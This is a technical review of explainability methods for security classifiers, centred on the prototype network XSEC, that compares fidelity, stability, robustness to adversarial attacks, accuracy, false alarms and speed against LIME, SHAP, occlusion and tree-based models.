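The comparison with prototypes is less distinctive than it sounds. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, prove that a common type of image classifier already has the form of a prototype network. Their theorem covers convolutional networks that average the encoder's output over all R positions and then apply a linear classifier. If hᵣ is the output at position r and cⱼ holds the weights for class j, the class score is

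(average of hᵣ) · cⱼ = average of (hᵣ · cⱼ)

The two sides are equal because averaging and multiplying by fixed weights can happen in either order. On the right, the network compares each position with the vector cⱼ, using the dot product as the similarity, and averages the results. The vector cⱼ can therefore count as the prototype of class j.

The theorem is about convolutional networks, but the same interpretation applies to a classifier of feature vectors with a linear last layer. There is only one position, so the class score is the dot product of the embedding and cⱼ, plus any bias. An ordinary phishing detector can therefore be described as comparing each page with one vector per class, but no one would consider its decisions explained.

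Boubekki and Clemmensen point out that these vectors make poor prototypes. On three image datasets, the vectors' average cosine similarity to the embeddings of their own class was only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. The weights only have to separate the classes, so they can point away from where the data lie.

They therefore compare this reading with KMEx, an existing method that obtains better prototypes from a trained network. KMEx leaves the encoder unchanged, clusters each class's training embeddings with k-means and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. It assigns a new item to the class of the nearest prototype. On a dataset of 200 bird species, KMEx had an accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 79.1% for the original network and 66.4% for the ProtoPNet they trained. Chen and colleagues had reported higher accuracy for ProtoPNet on birds, so the 66.4% may partly reflect the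 training setup.

A security team could try this on an existing detector without training a new encoder. The prototypes would determine the new classifier's verdicts, but they would not explain the original detector's verdicts where the two models disagree. The team would still lack feature scores, because the encoder mixes all the features before the comparison. XSEC's masks set it apart here more than its prototypes do.

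### What "faithful by design" guarantees

XSEC's structure guarantees that only the similarity scores determine the class probabilities, and that a feature whose mask value for a prototype is exactly 0 cannot affect the similarity score for that prototype. Neither property needs a fidelity test. The structure does not guarantee that the analyst's list ranks features by their effect on the verdict, or that a page and its prototype are alike in a way a person would recognise.

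Shreekumar and colleagues found that fidelity can vary even when the design stays the same. When they raised the number of prototypes per class from 10 to 20, accuracy improved on four of the five datasets. Fidelity did not improve on any of them, and it became poor on the two network datasets. They suggest that so many prototypes cannot form a useful embedding space when there are few features. All of these networks were equally "faithful by design", so builders have to repeat the fidelity tests for every trained network they intend to use.

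## Testing whether an explanation stays the same

XSEC gets a stability score of 1.0 on all five datasets. Shreekumar and colleagues obtained it by explaining the same items twice with the same trained network. That is the easiest of four changes an explanation may have to survive:

- a second run on the same page and the same network
- a small, harmless change to the page, such as one more character in its URL
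- retraining, which replaces the network with a new one of the same design
- an attack by someone who alters the page or the network on purpose

An explanation can survive one of these changes and not another, so calling it "stable" means little without naming the change.

### Running the explainer twice

Shreekumar and colleagues ran each method with two random seeds and compared the ten highest-ranked features from each run. If the two lists share seven features, the score is 0.7.

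Some of this overlap is luck. Two random lists of ten out of d features have 100/d features in common on average, which gives a score of 10/d. That is 0.07 for the 135 features of a PDF file and 0.26 for the 38 features of a web page. A simple correction sets chance to 0 and identical lists to 1:

corrected overlap = (overlap − 10/d) / (1 − 10/d)

The table gives the published scores, with the corrected values in brackets.

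| Task | Chance | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 0.07 | 0.116 (0.05) | 0.170 (0.10) | 0.381 (0.33) |
| Phishing | 0.26 | 0.559 (0.40) | 0.771 (0.69) | 0.704 (0.60) |
| Network intrusion | 0.26 | 0.419 (0.22) | 0.532 (0.37) | 0.740 (0.65) |
| Malware families | 0.10 | 0.192 (0.10) | 0.229 (0.14) | – |
| NSL-KDD | unknown | 0.560 | 0.586 | – |

For PDF files, LIME's explanations are barely more consistent between runs than chance would produce. An analyst who ran it again on the same alert would get an almost entirely different list of features. LIME's score is 0.44 higher for phishing than for PDF files, but chance accounts for 0.19 of that difference.

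Comparing the top ten features may understate the stability of a method that finds only a few important ones. LEMNA's importance scores for PDF files are about as concentrated as if four features had all the importance. If the same four features came first in every run and chance filled the other six places, the overlap would be 0.43. With three such features, it would be 0.34. LEMNA's actual overlap of 0.381 is between these, so its first three or four features may be quite stable. Reporting the overlap for the top three and top five as well would show whether they are.

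Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, saliency maps, ProtoPNet and the transformer all score 1.0 on every dataset, as XSEC does, because none of them samples at random. A team whose only problem with LIME is that its lists keep changing could switch to occlusion and keep its existing classifier.

SHAP can also give the same explanation on every run. Every SHAP configuration did so in the intrusion experiments by El-Mahmoud and colleagues because its computation was fixed. Where sampling is unavoidable, using more altered copies reduces the variation, but halving the random error in a surrogate's coefficients takes four times as many copies. Another option is to run LIME ten times and show the analyst only the features that appear in at least nine of the lists.

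### Why a repeatable explanation can still be wrong

Fixing the random seed raises LIME's score to 1.0 because both runs then use the same neighbours and return the same list, but it doesn't make the list more accurate.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that LIME's explanations could be less repeatable when it used neighbours that obeyed the protocol rules. They measured repetition with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten features with seven in common have an overlap of 0.7 but a Jaccard similarity of 7/13, or 0.54. Standard LIME repeated perfectly in 6 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. With neighbours that obeyed the rules, its scores for the same six combinations were between 0.39 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.575, which corresponds to an overlap of roughly 0.7.

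The experiment shows that the perfect scores depended on which neighbours LIME used, although it does not isolate the effect of the repair. An analyst who saw only the standard version would have thought the ranking was certain.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not explain why standard LIME's explanations were so repeatable. One possible reason is that the surrogate models were flat, with every coefficient at zero, as Warnecke and colleagues often found for harmless Android apps. A program that breaks ties by column order would then list the same features on every run and for every flow. Printing the coefficients would show whether this happened.

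LIME's feature list can also change between runs when its surrogate fits the classifier closely. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene ran LIME 30 times per setting, with 5,000 neighbours in each run. They replaced its linear surrogate with a decision tree, which reproduced nearly all the variation in the classifier's outputs. With normally distributed neighbours, the top-ten lists for one classifier still had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.71, so about two of the ten features changed from run to run. With neighbours from a Pareto distribution, which produces occasional very large values, the similarity for another classifier reached 0.99.

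The close fit may also reflect memorisation, since a large enough decision tree can memorise the classifier's output for each neighbour. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene do not report measuring the fit on new neighbours. They also explained only one flow from each of three classes, so their results are better evidence that the sampling distribution matters than that any particular distribution should be used.

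### Explainers that disagree with each other

Two explanation methods can each give the same result on every run and still name different features. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of explanation setups on each of four intrusion datasets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.31 across the datasets. The overlap between top-five lists ranged from 0.17 to 0.32, so two setups typically shared one or two of their top five features.

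Many of these pairs explain different classifiers, which may reach the same verdict for different reasons. Comparing explanations of a single network is fairer. For one neural network trained on NSL-KDD, the LIME and SHAP feature rankings had a correlation of −0.137, so features that ranked higher with LIME tended to rank slightly lower with SHAP.

The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. For the earlier classifier that reacts to the form or the icon, occlusion gives both features 0 and SHAP gives each about 0.5. Both calculations are correct, but an analyst who reads each list as "the reasons for the alert" would be misled by at least one of them.

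Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is right. Correlations between the modified versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were above 0.91 on two datasets and 0.97 on a third. Both methods explained the same network and used the same rule to choose reference flows, so they could easily share errors.

A self-explainable network has one built-in explanation, so users don't have to choose between explanation methods, but a post-hoc method could still produce a different explanation. For example, applying occlusion to XSEC could rank the features differently, because XSEC assigns the same importance to every feature in a mask.

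### Small changes that leave the verdict alone

In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) tested whether explanations stay the same when network flows change slightly. He trained three tree-based models to detect attacks on internet-connected devices and explained 100 flows with TreeSHAP. He then changed nine continuous features, such as packet rate and average packet size, by amounts on the scale of 1% of each feature's interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). He kept only changes that left the classification the same and moved the model's attack score by at most 0.05.

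| Model | Jaccard similarity of the top five | Rank correlation over all features |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.885 | 0.985 |
| Decision tree | 0.866 | 0.981 |
| XGBoost | 0.783 | 0.961 |

The overall rankings hardly changed, but the short lists of top features that an analyst would read changed more. For XGBoost, the typical altered flow kept four of its top five features. Doubling the size of the alterations to the flows lowered XGBoost's similarity from 0.783 to 0.749, and halving it raised the similarity to 0.818. For all three models, the scores also shifted more for attacks than for harmless flows, which is unfortunate because analysts investigate attacks.

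These differences come from the models and the altered flows, because TreeSHAP does not sample neighbours at random. A tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so a tiny change can move a flow across one. If the model then gives the same classification through different branches, a faithful explanation has to change. A low score on this test can therefore result from an erratic model or a poor explainer.

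Some of the altered flows may be impossible. Tolay kept values non-negative and within their usual range, but he does not describe checking that related features remained consistent with each other. When all packets in a flow have the same size, the minimum, average and maximum packet sizes are equal, and changing them independently usually puts them in the wrong order. Repairing each altered flow before running the model would fix this.

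Shreekumar and colleagues report no comparable test for XSEC. They limit how fast the encoder's output can change and expect this to keep explanations steady as well, but two other steps in XSEC weaken that effect.

The first is the steep similarity formula. With ε at 0.0001, moving an embedding from the prototype to a point 0.1 away lowers the similarity from 9.2 to 4.6. The importance scores can therefore change up to about 100 times as fast as the embedding.

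The second is the selection of the best three prototypes. Suppose the third- and fourth-best phishing prototypes have similarities of 0.70 and 0.69. If one extra character in the URL raises the fourth to 0.71, it takes third place. A feature that appears only in the displaced prototype's mask then drops from 0.70 to 0, even though the phishing probability barely changes. Adding up the masks of all ten phishing prototypes would remove this jump but make the explanation longer.

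### Small changes that flip the verdict

An explanation can also stay the same when it should not. *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that detects malware in the firmware of internet-connected devices. The network uses eight numbers, called concepts, instead of prototypes. It computes them from the first 1,024 bytes of a program and multiplies each by a weight that depends on the program. The products add up to the class score and also serve as the explanation.

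The network classified 99.4% of unaltered programs correctly, although always answering "harmless" would give about 98%. Changing each byte by at most 4, on a scale of 0 to 255, reduced accuracy to 10.4% with a one-step attack and 3.1% with a stronger, repeated one. The explanations barely changed, with cosine similarities to the originals of 0.973 and 0.957, respectively.

Two explanations can have a high cosine similarity even when the verdicts differ. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, mostly because they share a large first entry. If the verdict depends only on the sign of the second entry, the two vectors give opposite verdicts.

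The stability also did not come from the self-explaining design. Georgiades and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network of the same size, and its internal features had a cosine similarity of 0.99 under both attacks. The comparison is indirect because it uses features rather than explanations, but it suggests that high similarity is easy to achieve. The ordinary network was also much harder to fool, with an accuracy of 64.8% under the one-step attack and 46.0% under the repeated one.

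Georgiades and colleagues then converted the concept explanations into scores for individual bytes to compare them directly with post-hoc methods. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were more stable than the network's own explanations, and Grad-CAM was less stable. All of these results come from one dataset and one trained network.

One suggested check is to flag programs whose verdict changes while their concepts stay the same. This check requires an unaltered version of each program for comparison, which a team may have for a firmware update but not for an unfamiliar file.

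*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also found that more stable explanations can be of lower quality. It compared LIME and SHAP after changing inputs just enough to push them across the decision boundary. LIME kept more of its top features than SHAP did, but it also assigned importance to more irrelevant features and explained less of the classifier's behaviour. Keeping the same features is not clearly an advantage in this test, because the classifier's decision has changed.

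### Retraining the network

Shreekumar and colleagues do not report whether XSEC's explanations stay the same after retraining. They ran the explanation methods with two seeds but kept the same XSEC network. Security teams retrain classifiers regularly because attackers change their methods, so for a working system this gap matters more than the perfect score for repetition.

Explanations are likely to change between XSEC networks, because two networks may select different features from a redundant pair. Tolay found that XGBoost's own importance measure was heavily concentrated on a feature called Number. When he removed that feature and retrained the model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.98560 to 0.98557. An explanation of the first model could rank Number highest, even though the second model detects attacks about as well without it.

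A useful test would go as follows:

1. Train ten XSEC networks with the same settings and different seeds, which gives 45 pairs.
2. Explain the same test pages with all ten.
3. For each pair, keep the pages on which both networks agree, and calculate the corrected overlap of their top-ten lists.
4. Do the same with ten ordinary networks explained by occlusion, for comparison.

Two phishing lists with five features in common would have a corrected overlap of 0.32. Counting near-duplicate features as one would also make sense, since switching between them makes little difference to an analyst. Repeating the test with training data from different months would show how a routine update affects the explanations.

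Comparing two networks' masks directly requires first pairing each mask with the most similar one in the other network, because the order of the prototypes is arbitrary. The third phishing mask in one network may correspond to the eighth in the other.

If the overlap were low, XSEC's explanations could still be faithful to each network, but analysts should then treat a list as information about the current model rather than about phishing. XSEC also uses the same masks for every page, so new masks would change all the explanations at once. A team could avoid this by keeping the old masks and retraining only the encoder, the prototypes and the last layer, but the network could not then start using a feature that none of the old masks selects.

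### How often attacks change XSEC's verdict

Shreekumar and colleagues attacked XSEC and their adapted ProtoPNet on the phishing data, again with a one-step attack and a repeated one. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Largest change per feature | XSEC, one step | XSEC, repeated | ProtoPNet, one step | ProtoPNet, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.75% | 5.75% | 6.55% | 6.80% |
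| 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.70% | 28.35% | 38.15% |
| 0.3 | 46.95% | 52.15% | 41.45% | 84.15% |

They conclude that both networks are affected similarly, but XSEC did better in five of the six comparisons, and by a wide margin under the repeated attack. The limit on its encoder may be the reason. However, a repeated attack is normally much stronger than a single step, and for XSEC it made little difference. Both attacks follow the network's gradients, which may have been too small to guide them, because XSEC's similarities hardly change when an embedding is far from a prototype. An attack that does not use gradients would distinguish real robustness from this effect.

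The experiment did not include an ordinary network, so it cannot show whether prototypes make a classifier easier or harder to fool.

The altered vectors also may not describe real pages. The features are standardised, so a change of 0.01 presumably means a hundredth of a standard deviation. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation was 32 characters, this would change the URL's length by about a third of a character, which is impossible. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much impossible values matter by attacking a neural network for intrusion detection, then repairing the altered flows to obey the protocol rules. At a change of 0.1, the repair lowered the success rate of the one-step attack from 63.7% to 51.5% and that of the repeated attack from 74.6% to 58.8%. An attacker who followed the rules from the start might do better, but they leave this to future work.

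### Attacks on the explanation itself

An attacker might also try to change the explanation without changing the verdict, for example to mislead an investigation. Shreekumar and colleagues tested this kind of attack on the phishing data. The verdict stayed the same for 99.55% of the pages with XSEC and for all of them with LIME. The cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the attack was 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME.

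The attack probably doesn't account for all of this difference. Even when nobody alters the page, two LIME runs on the phishing data share only 56% of their top ten features. LIME's coefficients can also be negative, so two unrelated LIME explanations have a cosine similarity of about 0 on average.

XSEC's scores are never negative, and they all come from the same few masks. If the ten phishing masks selected separate groups of features of equal size, and two pages each matched three prototypes chosen at random, with equal similarities, their explanations would still have an average cosine similarity of 0.30. Overlapping masks would raise this value. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between two LIME runs on an unaltered page and the similarity between XSEC's explanations of different pages with the same verdict.

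The attack was also not designed for XSEC. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that the system is robust against an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker could target two weaknesses, the steep similarity formula and the competition for third place.

When someone has altered a flow, an explanation that points to the altered features is more useful than one that stays the same. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured how highly LIME ranked these features after attacks on the verdict. Their average rank was 73rd with standard LIME and 41st with LIME using valid neighbours. The score for ranking them first rose from 0.064 to 0.152, but an analyst who reads only the top ten features would still miss most of the altered ones.

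### When someone has tampered with the prototypes

The attacks described so far change the input. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) changed the prototype network itself. They took networks that recognise 200 bird species and replaced the bird prototypes with parts of car pictures. After further training, the accuracy of the best of three networks fell from 87.2% to 85.7%. The smallest network lost the most accuracy, falling from 84.5% to 77.8%.

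The manipulated networks explain their classification of a bird by its similarity to headlights and car doors. Nobody would accept such an explanation, but it correctly describes the comparison the network makes. The experiment shows that high accuracy is weak evidence of sensible prototypes. Convincing prototypes also warrant caution, because the network may match a wing to a wing for reasons as superficial as colour.

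In a second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek built hidden triggers into prototype networks that classify images of skin lesions and bone X-rays. Adding a small mark to an image then changed the prediction in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the network and the dataset. Accuracy on normal images fell by 0 to 6.4 percentage points. The explanations often did not highlight the mark, and in some cases they contained convincing evidence for the wrong prediction.

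These attacks require control over training, so they matter mainly to teams that get their network from someone else. Looking through the prototypes would not reveal a trigger, because the pictures that illustrate them do not contain one. The experiments used only images. XSEC's masks would confine a trigger to the features they select, but its prototypes have no readable form, and listing the nearest training pages would not expose the trigger if none of those pages contains it.

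## What the explanation costs in accuracy, false alarms and time

XSEC's average accuracy over its five tasks is 97.3%, about one percentage point below the best ordinary network that Shreekumar and colleagues trained. XSEC also more than doubles the false alarms on the phishing data, though they call the loss of accuracy a minimal compromise. In return, XSEC explains a verdict in about two milliseconds, which is much faster than LIME or SHAP but slower than the simplest gradient method.

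### From percentages to mistakes

| Task | XSEC | CNN | ProtoPNet | MLP or LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 99.80% | 99.85% | 97.55% |
| Phishing | 93.85% | 96.45% | 96.30% | 96.10% | 94.40% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.45% | 99.47% | 99.42% | 96.85% |
| Malware families | 94.79% | 96.53% | 96.56% | 95.72% | 95.70% |
| NSL-KDD | 99.92% | 99.96% | 100% | 99.92% | 98.00% |
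| Average | 97.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |

The CNN is an ordinary convolutional network. The LSTM, a recurrent network, replaces the MLP for NSL-KDD only.

When accuracy is close to 100%, a small difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in the number of mistakes. On about 2,000 PDF test files, XSEC makes 21 mistakes and the CNN makes 3. XSEC makes 123 mistakes on 2,000 phishing test pages, compared with 71 for the CNN, and 34 on 4,000 network flows, compared with 22. Averaged over the five tasks, XSEC's error rate is about 70% higher than the CNN's.

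The phishing gap is too large to be due to chance in which pages ended up in the test set. If both networks were equally accurate, a difference of 52 mistakes would be at least 3.7 standard deviations from the expected difference of zero. The gap of 12 mistakes on network flows could be chance. Shreekumar and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies when they retrain the same network, so small differences in the table mean little.

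### False alarms on phishing pages

Half of the 2,000 pages in the phishing test set are legitimate. XSEC wrongly flags 71 of these as phishing, compared with 31 for the CNN. It also misses 52 phishing pages, compared with 40 for the CNN, so most of its extra mistakes are false alarms.

Real traffic contains far fewer phishing pages than the test set. Among 100,000 legitimate pages and 1,000 phishing pages, the same rates would give:

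| | XSEC | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages caught | 948 | 960 |
| False alarms | 7,100 | 3,100 |
| Share of alerts that are phishing | 12% | 24% |

On the balanced test set, 93% of XSEC's alerts are correct. In this example, only about one in eight is correct, and an analyst would need to read more than 4,000 explanations of alerts that the CNN would not have raised.

A team can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the network flags a page, but this can only add to the phishing pages XSEC misses, and it already misses more than the CNN does. Even the CNN's 3,100 false alarms would be too many for most teams, so it would be more useful to compare how much phishing each network catches at a false positive rate such as 0.1%, but Shreekumar and colleagues report results at only one threshold.

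XSEC flags about 7 of 1,000 harmless PDF files, the MLP flags 1 and the CNN flags none. With a sample of 1,000 files, the CNN's actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

### Do the masks cause the loss?

The adapted ProtoPNet also uses prototypes, yet its average accuracy is almost the same as the CNN's. Fauvel and colleagues' traffic classifier lost no accuracy when they added a prototype layer. Prototypes alone are therefore unlikely to explain XSEC's loss of accuracy.

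The masks are a more likely cause. XSEC's score for a class is a sum with one term per prototype, and each term depends only on the features in that prototype's mask. Suppose a page with many input fields is usually phishing if its domain is new, but usually an ordinary shop if its domain is old. If no mask contains both features, the number of fields affects the class scores in the same way whatever the domain's age, so XSEC cannot learn the difference. The sparsity penalty keeps masks small, so they can include fewer of these combinations.

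Generalised additive models (GAMs) add up one curve per feature and don't model combinations of features. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs perform worse on data dominated by interactions among many features, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

Other differences could also contribute. Unlike ordinary networks, XSEC limits how fast its encoder's output can change, and Shreekumar and colleagues selected its final version partly for fidelity and sparsity. Its encoder is an MLP in four tasks, and the plain MLP and LSTM average 0.2 points less than the CNN.

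Training XSEC in three configurations would separate most of these causes: with every mask set to all ones, with learned masks but a very low sparsity weight, and as the complete network. Shreekumar and colleagues ran experiments that removed one loss at a time, which could have helped, but they report only fidelity, sparsity and stability for those experiments.

ProtoPNet has higher accuracy but no masks, so it has no built-in feature scores. Shreekumar and colleagues computed scores from gradients instead, and these did worse than XSEC's in the fidelity tests.

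### More prototypes, fewer mistakes

| Prototypes per class | PDF malware | Phishing | Network intrusion | Malware families | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 62.65% | 23.25% | 25.00% |
| 5 | 90.05% | 56.75% | 86.05% | 23.08% | 99.25% |
| 10 | 98.95% | 93.85% | 99.15% | 94.79% | 99.92% |
| 20 | 99.70% | 95.30% | 99.33% | 95.13% | 99.83% |
| 30 | 99.80% | 95.15% | 99.47% | 95.23% | 99.87% |

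With three prototypes per class, the phishing network labels every page legitimate. Going from 10 to 20 prototypes raises average accuracy over the five tasks to 97.9% and closes about half the gap to the CNN. This fits the idea that the masks limit accuracy, since more masks can cover more combinations of features.

Shreekumar and colleagues nevertheless use 10 prototypes for every task because adding more lowers fidelity. The drop is slight for PDF files but sharp for the two network tasks.

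The method of building the explanations may be partly to blame. Each explanation added up only the three best-matching masks, so it left out 7 of the predicted class's prototypes when there were 10 and 17 when there were 20. If the evidence is spread over more prototypes, three masks will capture less of it. Increasing the number of masks along with the number of prototypes would test this.

The best compromise depends on the task. For PDF files, 20 prototypes cut mistakes from 21 to 6 and false alarms from 7 to none, but fidelity drops slightly. That trade-off seems worth it for a malware filter. For phishing, 20 prototypes cut mistakes from 123 to 94 and false alarms from 71 to 56. With 30, the network misses fewer phishing pages, but false alarms rise back to 69.

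### Milliseconds per explanation

Shreekumar and colleagues timed each method on the whole test set, one item at a time, on a laptop with a small graphics processor. Dividing the total time by the number of PDF files, about 2,000, gives the time per file.

| Method | One PDF file | A million files |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.4 ms | 6 minutes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.3 ms | 22 minutes |
| XSEC | 1.7 ms | 28 minutes |
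| Integrated Gradients | 5.4 ms | 1.5 hours |
| Occlusion | 37 ms | 10 hours |
| LIME | 97 ms | 27 hours |
| SHAP | 201 ms | 56 hours |
| LEMNA | 1.15 s | 13 days |

XSEC was 58 times as fast as LIME here and 119 times as fast as SHAP. Saliency maps were faster than XSEC on all five tasks, and Guided Grad-CAM was faster on three. xNIDS, an explainer designed for intrusion detection, was the slowest method, taking about 1.8 seconds per flow.

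An analyst who spends several minutes on an alert won't notice whether its explanation took 2 milliseconds or 200. Even LEMNA could explain 1,000 alerts in about 20 minutes, and this could be done before anyone opened them. Speed matters more when a program uses the explanation to respond automatically, for example to decide which connections to block, or when a developer wants to explain a whole dataset.

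XSEC explains its decisions quickly, but it runs its encoder once per prototype on every file, even when nobody needs an explanation. A saliency map takes 0.4 ms, including the time to run the network it explains. If that was an ordinary network, XSEC takes at least 1.3 ms longer per file. An ordinary network that uses LIME only on flagged files would then take less time overall if it flagged fewer than about 1.4% of files.

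The timing also helps show which network the post-hoc methods explained. The saliency maps took less than a quarter of XSEC's time, but computing one for XSEC would require running XSEC first. The maps must therefore have explained a different, faster network, unless XSEC spends most of its time assembling the feature list.

Some of the slower methods could also be made faster. Occlusion, for example, runs the classifier on 135 altered copies of a PDF file. The copies do not depend on each other, so a program can process them in one batch, which should take much less than 135 times as long as processing a single copy.

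### Explaining millions of flows

Tolay also timed explanations on a larger scale. His three tree-based models detect attacks about equally well, with F1 scores between 0.981 and 0.984 on a balanced test set, but TreeSHAP's running time varies enormously between them.

| Model | False alarms per 100,000 harmless flows | Time to classify 5,000 flows | Time to explain 5,000 flows |
|---|---|---|---|
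| Decision tree | 972 | 0.0004 s | 5.6 s |
| Random forest | 227 | 0.025 s | 700.8 s |
| XGBoost | 460 | 0.004 s | 1.5 s |

The random forest raises the fewest false alarms but takes 476 times as long to explain as XGBoost. For the full test set of 3.1 million flows, Tolay projects 120 hours for the random forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost. These estimates come from the 5,000-flow sample run on one desktop-class computer, so a small device at the edge of a network could take much longer.

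Tolay found that explaining only the flows classified as attacks cut the work of explanation by about 51% on the balanced test set, but left missed attacks unexplained because the model had classified them as harmless. Tolay therefore also explained flows classified as harmless if their attack score was above a very low threshold. With XGBoost, this covered about 95% of the missed attacks and still saved 23% of the work.

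On the original mix of traffic, the same rule saved only 2.6% of the work, because 95% of those flows were attacks. On most real networks, harmless flows far outnumber attacks, but Tolay's figures imply that the rule selects about 53% of harmless flows for explanation. It would therefore save less than half of the work even on a network with almost no attacks.

Explaining missed attacks helps only if someone looks at flows that raised no alert. Most teams could start by explaining only the alerts and separately check a small sample of the other flows.

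### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability?

Researchers have argued for years about whether explainable models must lose accuracy, as XSEC does. Rudin (2018), who helped develop the early prototype networks for digits and birds, calls this necessity a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that when data consist of meaningful features, simple models such as logistic regression or short lists of rules often perform about as well as deep networks or boosted trees. In one of her examples, a model with three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 inputs to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

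Rudin also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of an interpretable model. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a given version of the data. Because the team could understand the results, they corrected errors in the data and built better features, which improved accuracy much more. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review by Rudin and colleagues, finds no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when this whole process is considered.

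Rudin also considers post-hoc explanations a poor alternative. She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would equal the black box, so nobody would need the original. This argument is convincing for a simple model meant to replace a complex one everywhere, but weaker for an explanation of a single verdict, because occlusion can measure exactly how one change to the input affects the output without reproducing the whole classifier.

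*Data over dialogue* (2025), which discusses medical AI, presents the opposing case. Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody fully understands, and the philosopher London concludes that medicine should put accuracy before interpretability when the two conflict. The US defence research agency DARPA assumed in 2016 that they usually conflict, because the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. Rudin objects that DARPA's well-known graph of this trade-off was not based on any data.

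*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) helps reconcile the two sides by showing that requiring interpretability can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. The requirement lowers accuracy if it excludes the best available model. But when there are few training examples, it can raise accuracy by preventing a flexible model from learning accidental patterns. Whether XSEC's masks raise or lower accuracy therefore depends on the data.

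Experiments on other kinds of data give mixed results:

- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models were less accurate than ensembles, but only by a limited amount. In a second study, of public policy, there was no direct trade-off, and the interpretable models were not automatically easier to explain.
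- *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network for tables that matched XGBoost on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on a third.

Whether a loss is small also depends on the use. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. On the phishing data, XSEC achieves 94% of the CNN's predictive power, if that means improvement over guessing, but it raises more than twice as many false alarms.

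Rudin claims that for tables of meaningful features, a careful developer can usually find an interpretable design that doesn't lose accuracy. XSEC loses accuracy on such tables, but it is only one design, so this result does not refute her claim. The experiments also used fixed datasets, so they could not show whether XSEC's explanations would help a developer improve the data.

### The missing comparison with trees

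Shreekumar and colleagues compare XSEC only with neural networks, and not with decision trees, random forests or boosted trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. The accuracy lost by using XSEC could therefore be larger than the gap between it and the CNN. A much simpler model might also do as well as XSEC.

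Evidence from intrusion detection supports the second possibility. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) compares a decision tree, a linear classifier and a small neural network on two datasets. It recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) because this measure is harder to inflate when one class is rare. The MCC is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing.

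| Classifier | MCC on 5G traffic | MCC on denial-of-service data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Neural network | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| Linear classifier | 0.982 | 0.944 |

The neural network was deliberately simple, with two layers of ten units. A larger one might have done better, but it could have improved very little on the tree. Subasi and colleagues conclude that existing intrusion datasets do not require deep networks and that trees should be the first models to try.

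They also cite studies in which decision trees scored at least 0.99 on UNSW-NB15 and perfectly on NSL-KDD, the datasets behind XSEC's two network tasks. These scores make it likely that a tree would be a serious competitor on those tasks, but they don't show that trees outperform XSEC, because the studies used different features and test sets.

Near-perfect scores can also mean that a dataset is too easy. For example, copies of the same flow in both the training and test sets would inflate the scores. Tolay found that 55% of the rows in his data were exact duplicates and removed them before training. His decision tree still reached an F1 score of 0.981 on the balanced test set, so duplicates do not explain why trees do well on this data.

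High accuracy can hide a high false-alarm rate when nearly all the data are attacks. Over 99% of the flows in the denial-of-service data were attacks, so a neural network using only three features was 99.8% accurate even though it flagged 131 of the 635 harmless flows, or 20.6%. Subasi and colleagues describe this as one false alarm in every five predictions, which would be roughly true only on a network where nearly all traffic is harmless. XSEC's two-class datasets are balanced, so its accuracy figures do not hide false alarms in this way.

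A decision tree explains a verdict exactly, by the conditions on the path that led to it. The path is not always easy to read, since a tree such as Tolay's can apply up to 20 conditions to a flow. A random forest or XGBoost combines hundreds of trees, so users normally need a post-hoc method such as TreeSHAP, which has the problems of Shapley values.

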